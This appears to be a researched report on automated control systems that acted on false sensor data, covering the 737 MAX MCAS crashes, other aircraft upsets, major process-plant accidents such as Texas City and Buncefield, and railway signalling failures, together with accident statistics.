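The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines in redesigned casings. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, Boeing found during development that the engines would probably worsen the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

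Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack is high. It activates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators told victims' families that the system relied too heavily on a single sensor.

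### Lion Air Flight 610

In October 2018 a nearly new Lion Air MAX repeatedly lost the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display. Engineers reset and tested the equipment several times, and on 28 October one of them replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a repaired unit from another 737. The replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees. The engineer did not record the results of the installation test. He later gave investigators photographs as evidence of the work, but one was taken before the new sensor arrived and others showed a different aircraft.

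That evening a crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. The control column began shaking at takeoff to warn of a stall, and MCAS then pushed the nose down several times. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. The captain then switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

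The captain reported a warning light and disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but did not mention the shaking control column, the runaway stabiliser or the switches he had used to stop it. An engineer in Jakarta therefore flushed air lines and cleaned an electrical connector, then released the aircraft for its next flight.

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The captain's column shook again, and the pilots' instruments again disagreed. About two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS, but nobody on board knew this because Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The crew retracted the flaps again around five minutes after takeoff.

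Over about the next five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew used the electric trim switches to raise it. Meanwhile the first officer searched for and then read the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the stabiliser. The captain then asked him to take over.

The first officer's trim inputs were mostly too short. In the next minute, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 5.4 units on the trim scale to 0.3, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. He pulled back on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

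### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied partly on pilots correcting the system when it malfunctioned. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would react within three seconds. It also assumed that they would control the aircraft with the column, use electric trim to relieve the force needed to hold it, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if necessary.

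The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but MCAS went on moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he applied trim. On the second activation, he took eight seconds to apply trim. Pulling back was a reasonable first move, because on earlier 737s it stopped the stabiliser from moving in the opposite direction. Boeing had to bypass that cutout for MCAS to work.

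The delay mattered because MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.27 degrees per second. In three seconds it moved 0.81 degrees, but in just over nine it could reach its limit of 2.5 degrees. The limit was originally 0.6 degrees, and Boeing raised it for low speeds when it extended MCAS to cover them. Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation only went up to 0.6 degrees.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". That grade did not require the more detailed analyses of how a single failed part could affect the aircraft. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have identified the single sensor as a weakness. Boeing also didn't simulate a false sensor reading, which would have set off the other warnings. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one, because they assumed pilots would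 fully correct each one before the next. But MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot stopped trimming, so small errors in correction could add up.

Better training and maintenance could have prevented this crash, but they would not have removed the weakness in the design. The strongest argument for blaming the crew and airline is that another crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. Instructors had also recorded weaknesses in the first officer's flying and situational awareness, and a full account of the earlier flight might have kept the aircraft on the ground. But the earlier crew had a third pilot to help and still took far longer than three seconds to understand the problem.

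### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and the fix

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told operators about MCAS and reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, just over four months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had suddenly begun to show about 75 degrees.

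Knowing about MCAS helped this crew choose the right switches, and they did switch off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure required. But the engines were still at takeoff power and the aircraft was flying very fast, so air loads made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots then restored electric power to the stabiliser, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) includes simulator tests of the forces on the column and the hand wheel.

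The investigators disagreed about the rest of the explanation. The Ethiopian bureau's statement of probable cause covers only MCAS, Flightradar24 reports. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after the bureau left them out of its final report, and French investigators also published theirs. The NTSB said an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the bureau's criticism of the missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to operators four months before the crash.

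Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In October 2019, while the changes still awaited approval, Boeing described three limits on the revised MCAS:

- it activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree
- it activates only once in response to a false reading
- pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly safely without it for the rest of a flight. When the FAA approved the aircraft's return in November 2020, it also required simulator training for MAX pilots, which MCAS was meant to make unnecessary.

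### When three sensors were not enough

A computer with three sensors can reject a faulty one by comparing it with the other two, but the 2008 upset of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, showed that this method can fail. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief bursts of false readings.

When the A330's flight control computers detected a false angle of attack, they ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that if another false reading arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. They accepted an angle of about 50 degrees and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and a second, smaller dive followed within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people on board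 were hurt, 12 of them seriously, many because they hit the ceiling.

The bureau knew of no similar event in more than 28 million hours of A330 and A340 flying. The designers had anticipated false readings, but not readings with that timing. Airbus changed the software to prevent it from happening again.

Comparing sensors also fails if two of them are wrong in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same angle after takeoff from Bilbao. The computers used those two readings instead of the correct one and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

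The November 2025 recall involved false data inside a computer, a problem that an extra sensor would not have solved. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down with its autopilot engaged. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus identified one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons as a possible cause, and said intense solar radiation could corrupt its data. European regulators warned that, at worst, an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

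Airbus told airlines to correct the problem on about 6,000 aircraft before their next regular flights. Most aircraft only had to go back to an earlier software version, which took a few hours, and airlines finished nearly all the work within days. The radiation explanation is less certain. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar activity that day had been unremarkable and that a cosmic ray was a likelier source.

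Qantas 72, the Lufthansa flight and the JetBlue flight all happened well above the ground, and nobody died. The MAX crews had only a few thousand feet in which to recover, and MCAS kept repeating its error. These different outcomes are weak evidence of how often such faults occur, because a brief dive at cruising altitude may kill no one and so be left out of fatal accident statistics.

### The current mix

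In 2016–2025, loss of control was still the deadliest category in Boeing's data on large jets.

| Main category | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 6 | 428 | 38% |
| Bird strike | 1 | 179 | 16% |
| System failure, not engines | 3 | 160 | 14% |
| Leaving, missing or hitting the runway badly | 6 | 123 | 11% |
| Controlled flight into terrain | 1 | 4 | Under 1% |
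| All others | 14 | 221 | 20% |
| Total | 31 | 1,115 | 100% |

A single crash can dominate a category. The bird-strike row, for example, consists entirely of the crash of Jeju Air Flight 2216 at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024. The largest change from earlier periods is in the terrain row, which is nearly empty. From 2008 to 2017, 13 terrain accidents killed 600 people on board, according to Boeing figures in *LOC-I Accidents Led Other Categories, Data Show* (Werfelman, 2018).

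IATA counted no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, and the only earlier year without one was 2020. But Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists six for 2025, five of them fatal. The foundation includes smaller and older aircraft, which explains part of the difference. One of the six was the crash of a Jetstream 32 turboprop into the sea off Honduras, which killed 12 people. That aircraft is heavy enough for IATA's data, so IATA may have put the accident in another category.

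### Where the MAX crashes and Air India 171 are counted

The two MAX crashes had the same underlying fault, but Boeing puts them in different categories. Its worldwide chart doesn't name individual accidents, but the categories can be inferred from its regional tables. Eastern and southern Africa had one fatal accident in 2016–2025, categorized as a system failure. It killed 157 people, which identifies it as Ethiopian 302. The Asia-Pacific table has no system failures, and loss of control is its only plausible category for Lion Air's 189 deaths. Boeing's description of that crash, reproduced in *Reversal* (Werfelman, 2020), also says that control was lost.

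The choice makes a large difference to the share of deaths.

| Treatment of the 2016–2025 accidents | Loss-of-control accidents | Share of deaths on board |
|---|---|---|
| As in Boeing's data | 6 of 31 | 38% |
| Both MAX crashes as loss of control | 7 of 31 | 52% |
| Both MAX crashes as system failure | 5 of 31 | 21% |
| As in Boeing's data, with Air India 171 added as undetermined | 6 of 32 | 32% |

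The categories in both middle rows are defensible. The aircraft left their intended paths and the crews didn't recover them, but the trouble began with a bad sensor. Neither category shows that software acted on false data.

Airbus's aircraft generations also obscure the MAX by placing it in generation 3, which began in 1980. Two crashes caused by flight-control software introduced in 2017 therefore count towards the older generation's record, so generation 4's better record does not reflect all recent automation.

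Both makers' 2026 summaries leave out Air India 171 as undetermined. A preliminary report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau in July 2025 found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" within a second of each other, moments after takeoff. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. Someone moved the switches back about ten seconds later, but the engines did not recover in time. The report did not establish how or why the switches had moved, and it recommended no action to the aircraft or engine makers. So far, there is no good basis for counting the crash as an automation accident.

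Older Boeing editions included undetermined accidents in their totals, so the last row of the table matches earlier practice most closely. The match is imperfect because the 2008–2017 data left out Malaysia Airlines 370, which was still missing.

### Did severe upsets become more common?

Boeing's figures show what happened after loss of control overtook terrain collisions as the leading killer.

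| | 2008–2017 | 2009–2018 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fatal accidents | 55 | 51 | 31 |
| Fatal loss-of-control accidents | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Their share of fatal accidents | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Deaths on board in those accidents | 1,129 | 1,181 | 428 |
| Their share of deaths on board | 50% | 48% | 38% |

The first two periods have nine years in common, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of replacing 2008 with 2018. The second period had one fewer accident but 52 more deaths, and loss of control's share barely changed. The first and last periods are a better comparison because they overlap by only two years.

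The rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by an estimated 60% or so between 2008–2017 and 2016–2025, from about 0.056 to 0.021 per million departures. These rates assume about 250 million departures in the first period, based on Boeing's overall fatal accident rate of 0.22 per million, and about 285 million in the second, based on its regional rates. Counting both MAX crashes as loss of control would still leave a fall of about half. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there were so few accidents, but Airbus's longer record also shows a decline.

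Changes in loss of control's share of accidents and deaths are harder to judge. It fell from 25% to 19% of fatal accidents, but would have risen if two of the other accidents had been loss of control instead. Its share of deaths fell from 50% to 38% under Boeing's classification, but would have risen slightly, to 52%, if Ethiopian 302 had been counted as loss of control. So severe upsets became rarer per flight, while their share of deaths either fell or stayed about the same, depending on how that crash is classified.

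Upsets caused by automation acting on false data are a much smaller group, and these totals can hide a change in it. The clearest fatal case in the 2008–2017 data is Turkish 1951, which killed nine people. The two MAX crashes account for 346 deaths in the 2016–2025 data, or 31% of Boeing's total. Deaths increased greatly, but going from one accident to two can't establish a rising rate. The details of the crashes are stronger evidence, because without MCAS a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would have left both crews with false warnings and an aircraft they could still fly.

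## Chemical, oil and nuclear plants

Refinery and power station operators depend on sensors even more than pilots do, because they cannot see inside a closed tower or a reactor. In four accidents between 1979 and 2005, control room operators acted on readings that were false or meant less than they thought. At Three Mile Island and Milford Haven they had far too many alarms, while at Texas City and Buncefield the backup alarm never sounded.

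### How a plant is automated

A large plant can have hundreds of control loops. A computer shows the readings in a control room and sounds an alarm when one crosses a limit. The operator then has to work out what is wrong and respond.

If that doesn't happen in time, a separate safety system should shut the process down. In a reactor, it does so by inserting rods that stop the chain reaction. Engineers try to give the safety system its own sensors, logic and valves, so that one fault cannot disable both systems. Many vessels also have relief valves, which open when the pressure gets too high. Under *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), inspectors should look in detail at any plant where an automatic safety system is the only protection against a hazard.

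A control loop can hide a fault, as Bainbridge warned. Suppose a loop keeps a tank half full with the inlet valve 40% open, and the tank begins to leak. The level dips, so the loop opens the valve to 50% and the level recovers. As the leak grows, the valve opens to 70% and then 90%, while the display still shows a half-full tank. Once the valve is fully open, the loop can't add any more flow, and the level drops quickly. The level alarm sounds only then, although anyone comparing the flow into the tank with the flow out could have found the leak much earlier.

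### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. Rising pressure opened a relief valve in the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

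When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system was sending power to open it. The heat in the pipe beyond the valve should have been a clue, but the operators were used to high temperatures there because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

Emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators reduced the flow. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, which they had been trained not to let fill completely. That level could be high even when the reactor core was not fully under water, because water was boiling elsewhere in the system and escaping from the top of the tank. No instrument directly measured the water level over the core. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

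The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. This is an *alarm flood*, meaning more alarms than an operator can read and act on in the time available. The commission also concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. That is a good reason to make safety systems hard to override, though an automatic system could have made the same mistake. The operators overrode this one because their instruments and training misled them, and a designer relying on the same instruments could have built that error into the automation.

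### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and upset several process units. A valve at the outlet of one tower was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up and reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the storm, a pipe there broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

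HSE's investigators found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if every alarm had been accurate, nobody could have read, interpreted and acted on each one at that speed.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes other problems besides the flood of alarms: the control screens gave no overview of the process, the refinery had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An overview of flows might have shown that more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it, regardless of what the valve display showed.

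### Texas City, 2005

During a start-up, operators of a normally automatic plant do much of the work by hand. At its Texas City refinery in March 2005, BP was restarting a unit that included a 170-foot tower for separating light liquids from heavy ones. The procedure was to fill the bottom of the tower until its level instrument read 50%, about six and a half feet, and let a control loop hold the level there. Reliable Plant, a trade publication, reported that the operators usually started with much more liquid and left the drain valve under manual control, because losing the flow could damage a furnace.

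The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the start-up from electronic records and 370 interviews. According to its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the night crew filled the tower to 13 feet. The level instrument, which could not measure above 9 feet, read 99%. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. A second, separate alarm should also have sounded but did not, and nobody noticed.

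The day crew found one line in the logbook about the night's work. The operator at the control board believed he had been told not to send the heavy liquid to storage, so he closed the drain valve. At 9:51 a.m. the crew began pumping more liquid into the tower. For about three hours almost nothing left the tower, although a faulty flow reading showed 4,300 barrels a day going out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the level instrument read 78%, or 7.9 feet.

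The level reading had also been falling, so the tower seemed to be draining. The instrument worked by buoyancy, and once liquid covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the liquid warmed. It was also badly calibrated from data sheets that the refinery had probably not updated since 1975, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

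Liquid then spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves emptied into a drum with a stack open to the air, and flammable liquid shot out of the top. The vapour exploded at 1:20 p.m., injuring 180 people and killing 15 in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

Automatic control might have prevented this even with the bad instrument. The level readings that CSB gives stayed well above the 50% target, so a working control loop set to automatic would have opened the drain valve. The tower also had no device to stop the feed when the level was too high. A CSB investigator quoted by Reliable Plant called procedures "the least reliable safeguard" and said modern control systems shut off the flow automatically.

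The CSB attributed the accident more to the company than to the crew. BP's supervisors knew that the level instrument needed repair but went ahead with the start-up. One operator was controlling three process units, although a staffing review had recommended a second operator whenever this unit was started up. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and they had no simulator on which to practise start-ups. Texas City is evidence for more automation in one respect, because the unit lacked an automatic shut-off, but a shut-off in the same refinery would have depended on the same neglected maintenance.

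### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, had an automatic shut-off, but it failed. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazards in England as the COMAH Competent Authority, spent more than four years investigating why.

According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, Tank 912 was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005. The control room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms were set at different heights, but all used the stuck reading, so none could go off. An independent switch near the top of the tank should have closed the pipeline valves, but it also failed, and petrol began to overflow at 5:37. The vapour exploded just after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people. Nobody died, perhaps because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door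 was fairly quiet.

The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers left the padlock off because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. As a result, a routine test could leave the switch disabled.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always log the fault. The gauge worked often enough for people to rely on it to run the depot, which is close to what Wiener and Curry feared from moderately reliable equipment. One supervisor did ask for another backup switch.

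The supervisors also used the alarms as a routine control, to tell them when to stop filling. They did this partly because two of the three pipelines that fed the depot were controlled from elsewhere, and their single screen could fully show only one tank at a time. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of these pipelines rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the screen. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if a level stayed still while fuel was flowing in, which would have caught this fault. The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

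### Where control systems go wrong

HSE had already tried to find out at what stage such faults enter a control system. Its *Out of control* (2003) analysed 34 incidents and gave each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the percentage for each cause, from which we can calculate the number of incidents.

| Where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
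|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification sets out what a system has to do, before anyone designs it. Faults in specification and design account for 59% of the incidents. Including installation faults, 65% of the incidents had causes that were built in before the plant started running. This fits Bainbridge's point that designers who distrust operators also make mistakes.

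HSE's 15% figure for operators and maintenance staff can't be applied to plant accidents in general, because HSE studied failures of control systems and its 34 cases may leave out accidents in which people mishandled a working system. HSE also chose cases to show that obvious defects were preventable, and it notes that the analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995, ten years before Texas City and Buncefield. A single primary cause can also be hard to pick, as at Buncefield, which had a badly explained switch, a faulty installation and a gauge that nobody properly repaired.

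### Alarm standards and separate safety systems

After Three Mile Island, US regulators required reactors to show directly whether their relief valves were open. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a widely used guide to alarms in 1999, and American and international standards followed in 2009 and 2014. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. A common benchmark defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and at Milford Haven each operator's share was about 125.

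There is little public evidence on whether alarm loads have fallen since. Plants generally don't have to publish their alarm counts, and the companies that do are probably those that succeeded in reducing them. Alarm floods still happen. In September 2022 two workers died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, after liquid again overflowed from a vessel. The CSB found that the control room had received more than 3,700 alarms in the preceding 12 hours or so, an average of about 50 every ten minutes, shared among several operators. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, the CSB repeated its warning from the Toledo investigation that such overflows keep recurring.

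At Texas City and Buncefield, the operators needed a working alarm or an automatic shut-off, and fewer alarms would not have prevented the accidents. International standards published from 1998 onwards set out how reliable a safety system has to be and how separate it should be from ordinary control. After Buncefield, the official investigation board recommended that large petrol tanks have automatic overfill protection that shares no equipment with the gauge. The depot already had something similar, but a separate system helps only if the people who install and test it know how it works. That knowledge is harder to require in a standard than a second sensor.

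### Whether accident rates fell

Process plants have no long-running accident rate comparable to aviation's accidents per million flights, so nobody can say with much confidence whether plants became safer as companies automated them, or by how much.

For years, companies mostly tracked injuries such as slips and falls. Texas City had a very low injury rate before the explosion, although 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years. The industry did not publish a standard for counting process-safety events, such as significant leaks, until April 2010, after a recommendation from the CSB. Trade associations now collect data on the standard's two most serious classes of event, which are suitable for national reporting. But plants had been using computer control for decades by 2010, so even a steep fall in these rates would be weak evidence about the effect of automation. The standard's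 third edition, in 2021, also changed which releases count, which complicates comparisons between rates before and after that year.

Lists of large losses go back further. The best known, compiled by the insurance broker Marsh, ranks accidents at oil, gas and petrochemical sites by the cost of the property damage. The ranking is useful to insurers, but it doesn't adjust for the number of plants or hours of operation, so it isn't a rate. Plants have also become larger and more valuable, so the same explosion costs more. And a release of toxic gas can kill thousands of people, as at Bhopal in 1984, while doing little damage to property.

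Even basic comparisons are uncertain, such as how much more likely incidents are during start-ups than in normal operation. Start-ups matter here because people still do much of the work by hand. CSB gives two figures. In 1996 Amoco, which then owned Texas City, concluded from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, put the figure at five times and said that most process-safety incidents happen during start-up. If "five times" means a rate per hour, start-ups would have to take up more than a sixth of operating time to produce most of the incidents, but the center calls them a small part of a plant's life. It may have been comparing numbers of incidents, which would make the rate per hour far higher than five times.

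HSE's research, however, attributes releases of hazardous substances to poor control of the process, especially during normal operation, according to its *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)*. This is compatible with Amoco's figure, since a rare activity can be dangerous per hour and still cause a minority of accidents, but it is hard to reconcile with the center's claim about most incidents. A high accident rate during start-up also wouldn't prove that manual control is the problem, because temperatures and pressures are changing and workers have often just reassembled the equipment.

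Aviation also has thousands of nearly identical aircraft, which Airbus can sort into generations. Most plants are one-offs that their owners modernise piece by piece, so there is no clean way to compare them before and after modernisation. Incident reporting is also weaker than in aviation. Eight serious releases had come from the same Texas City stack in the years before the explosion, and the refinery investigated three of them at most.

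## Railways and driverless metros

Unlike process plants, railways have decades of accident figures that can be compared with traffic. They are also the clearest test of automation that limits the operator, because the driver's job is narrow. A train can only move along its track, so the driver mainly controls its speed from moment to moment. A stopped train is usually safe, so Bainbridge's remedy of automatic shutdown suits railways well.

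### How automatic train protection works

Signals divide a line into sections and normally let only one train into each. Automatic train protection makes a train obey them even if the driver does not. A modern version such as the European Train Control System (ETCS) works roughly like this:

1. Equipment on the track detects which sections contain a train. Many lines use *track circuits*, which send a current through the rails. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, so if none reaches the far end, the system assumes that a train is there.
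2. The signalling computer works out how far each train may go and how fast, and sends this to the train.
3. A computer on the train measures its speed and position. It then calculates a *braking curve*, the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time.
4. If the train gets too close to the curve, the computer warns the driver. If the driver doesn't slow down, it applies the brakes.

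A train that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so with a distance *d* left, its speed must be no more than √(2*ad*). At a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 160 km/h needs about 1,410 metres. With 500 metres left the limit is 95 km/h, and with 100 metres left it is 43 km/h. Real systems add margins for slopes, poor grip and the time the brakes take to work.

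Track circuits are designed to fail safely. If a wire breaks, no current arrives, and the section appears to contain a train. Railway engineers call the opposite a *wrong-side failure*, in which a fault makes the line look safer than it is.

Britain chose a cheaper system for most of its network. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the industry had largely installed by the end of 2003, brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It checks the train only at certain points, and not every signal has it.

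### What train protection achieved

Andrew Evans of Imperial College London has compiled and analysed data on Europe's fatal train collisions and derailments. According to a summary of his work by PACTS, a British transport safety council, the rate of these accidents per train-kilometre fell by 5.6% a year from 1990 to 2019, or 78% in all, and the mix of causes seems not to have changed. But ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that, in the version Evans published in a journal, trains passing red signals caused 40% of these accidents in the 1990s and 21% in the 2010s. He attributed the fall to train protection.

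If the journal figures are right, the overall accident rate fell by 5.6% a year, or about 68% between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s. On the same figures, accidents caused by passed signals fell by about 83% per train-kilometre, and all others by about 58%. If accidents caused by passed signals had fallen only as much as the others, the overall fall would have been 58%, so train protection may explain about ten percentage points of the improvement. This estimate is rough, because train protection also prevents some derailments caused by speeding, and better driver training may have reduced the number of passed signals.

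TPWS does not prevent drivers from passing red signals, but it usually stops the train before it hits anything. At Purley, it stopped a freight train 35 metres past a red signal (Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch [RAIB], 2007). At Didcot a year later, it worked correctly but the train still ended up on the junction (RAIB, 2008). The number of passed signals is therefore a poor measure of the system's value. By industry estimates that also account for how likely each case was to end in a collision, the risk fell by around 90% in the years after 2001, though TPWS was not the only change.

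*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns in the twelve years from 2008 to 2019.

More recent European figures are less encouraging. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU 2024* (2024) counts 18 fatal collisions and derailments in 2020–2022. At Evans's estimated rate for 2019, 3.89 a year, we would expect about 12 in three years. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of 18 or more would be about 5%, so this could be bad luck, but it could also mean that progress has stopped. The worst recent accident in the agency's report, a head-on collision at Tempi in Greece in February 2023, killed 57 people. A stationmaster had sent a passenger train onto the same track as a freight train, and the line had no working train protection to stop them.

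In the United States, Congress required *Positive Train Control* in 2008, after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The system brakes trains to prevent collisions, derailments caused by speeding, and movements into work zones or through wrongly set switches. Railroads finished installing it on about 57,500 miles of route in December 2020.

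The NTSB believes such a system would have prevented more than 150 accidents since 1969, which killed more than 300 people. That is about three accidents and six deaths a year. The count is based on a judgement about what would have happened, and it assumes that the equipment would have worked.

Accident rates since then provide little evidence of whether that judgement was right. Transportation Today's *FRA: 2025 safest year in rail industry's record* reports that the overall train accident rate fell by 14% from 2024 to 2025, and that accidents due to human factors fell by nearly 20%. But railroads were already using Positive Train Control on the required lines in both years. Many train accidents also happen at low speed in yards, where railroads don't have to use it.

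In *Rail Safety*, Evans (2022) attributes about 3% of railway deaths, excluding suicides, to train accidents. Most of the other people killed are trespassers or people at level crossings, and a train often can't stop in time for someone who steps in front of it.

### Fort Totten and Wenzhou

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train running under automatic control hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the accident to a fault in the electronics of a track circuit. The fault produced a stray signal that reached the receiver without going through the rails, so that section of track looked empty even when a train was in it.

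The train control system should have given both trains speeds that kept them apart. But according to an NTSB recommendation letter, it stopped sending speed commands to the train it could not detect. That train halted, while the one behind it kept receiving speed commands for a clear line. The second train's operator braked when she saw the stopped train, but too late to avoid hitting it.

Technicians had replaced a component of this circuit five days earlier. The system had been failing to detect trains there ever since, but they had enough speed to roll into the next section. The train that stopped was going more slowly because its operator was driving manually.

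Metro had a warning in 2005, when trains nearly collided near Rosslyn after a similar failure. The NTSB later found that the Rosslyn circuit had shown the problem since at least 1988. Metro developed a better test after the 2005 incident, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Metro also treated track circuit alarms as minor issues that needed no action, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC Metro crash was failure of both track circuits and safety culture*. After the crash, Metro went back to manual driving and did not resume automatic operation until December 2024.

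Two years after Fort Totten, on 23 July 2011, a high-speed train hit another near Wenzhou, China, killing 40 people. The Chinese government's investigation found that lightning had damaged signalling equipment at Wenzhou South station. After the failure, the equipment should have shown the track section as occupied. Because of a design flaw, it kept using the last information it had received, from when the section was empty, so the signals stayed green.

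The lightning also disrupted the track circuits, so the first train's protection system stopped it. The driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again at low speed. Meanwhile, a dispatcher let the second train continue, and it hit the first at 99 km/h. Staff knew something was wrong with the signalling, and the investigators criticised their handling of the problem as well as the design and approval of the equipment.

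### The Cambrian line

The Cambrian line in Wales has used the European Train Control System (ETCS) instead of trackside signals since 2011. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran along it without the temporary speed limits that should have appeared on their drivers' displays, but nobody was hurt. One train approached a level crossing at 50 mph, where the limit was 19 mph to give people time to get off the crossing.

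Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* explains that the speed limits failed to load when a signalling computer restarted automatically the evening before. A screen wrongly showed that they had loaded. Hobson's *Cambrian ETCS failure to be investigated* reports that the signallers had no indication of anything abnormal. A driver told them about the problem, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

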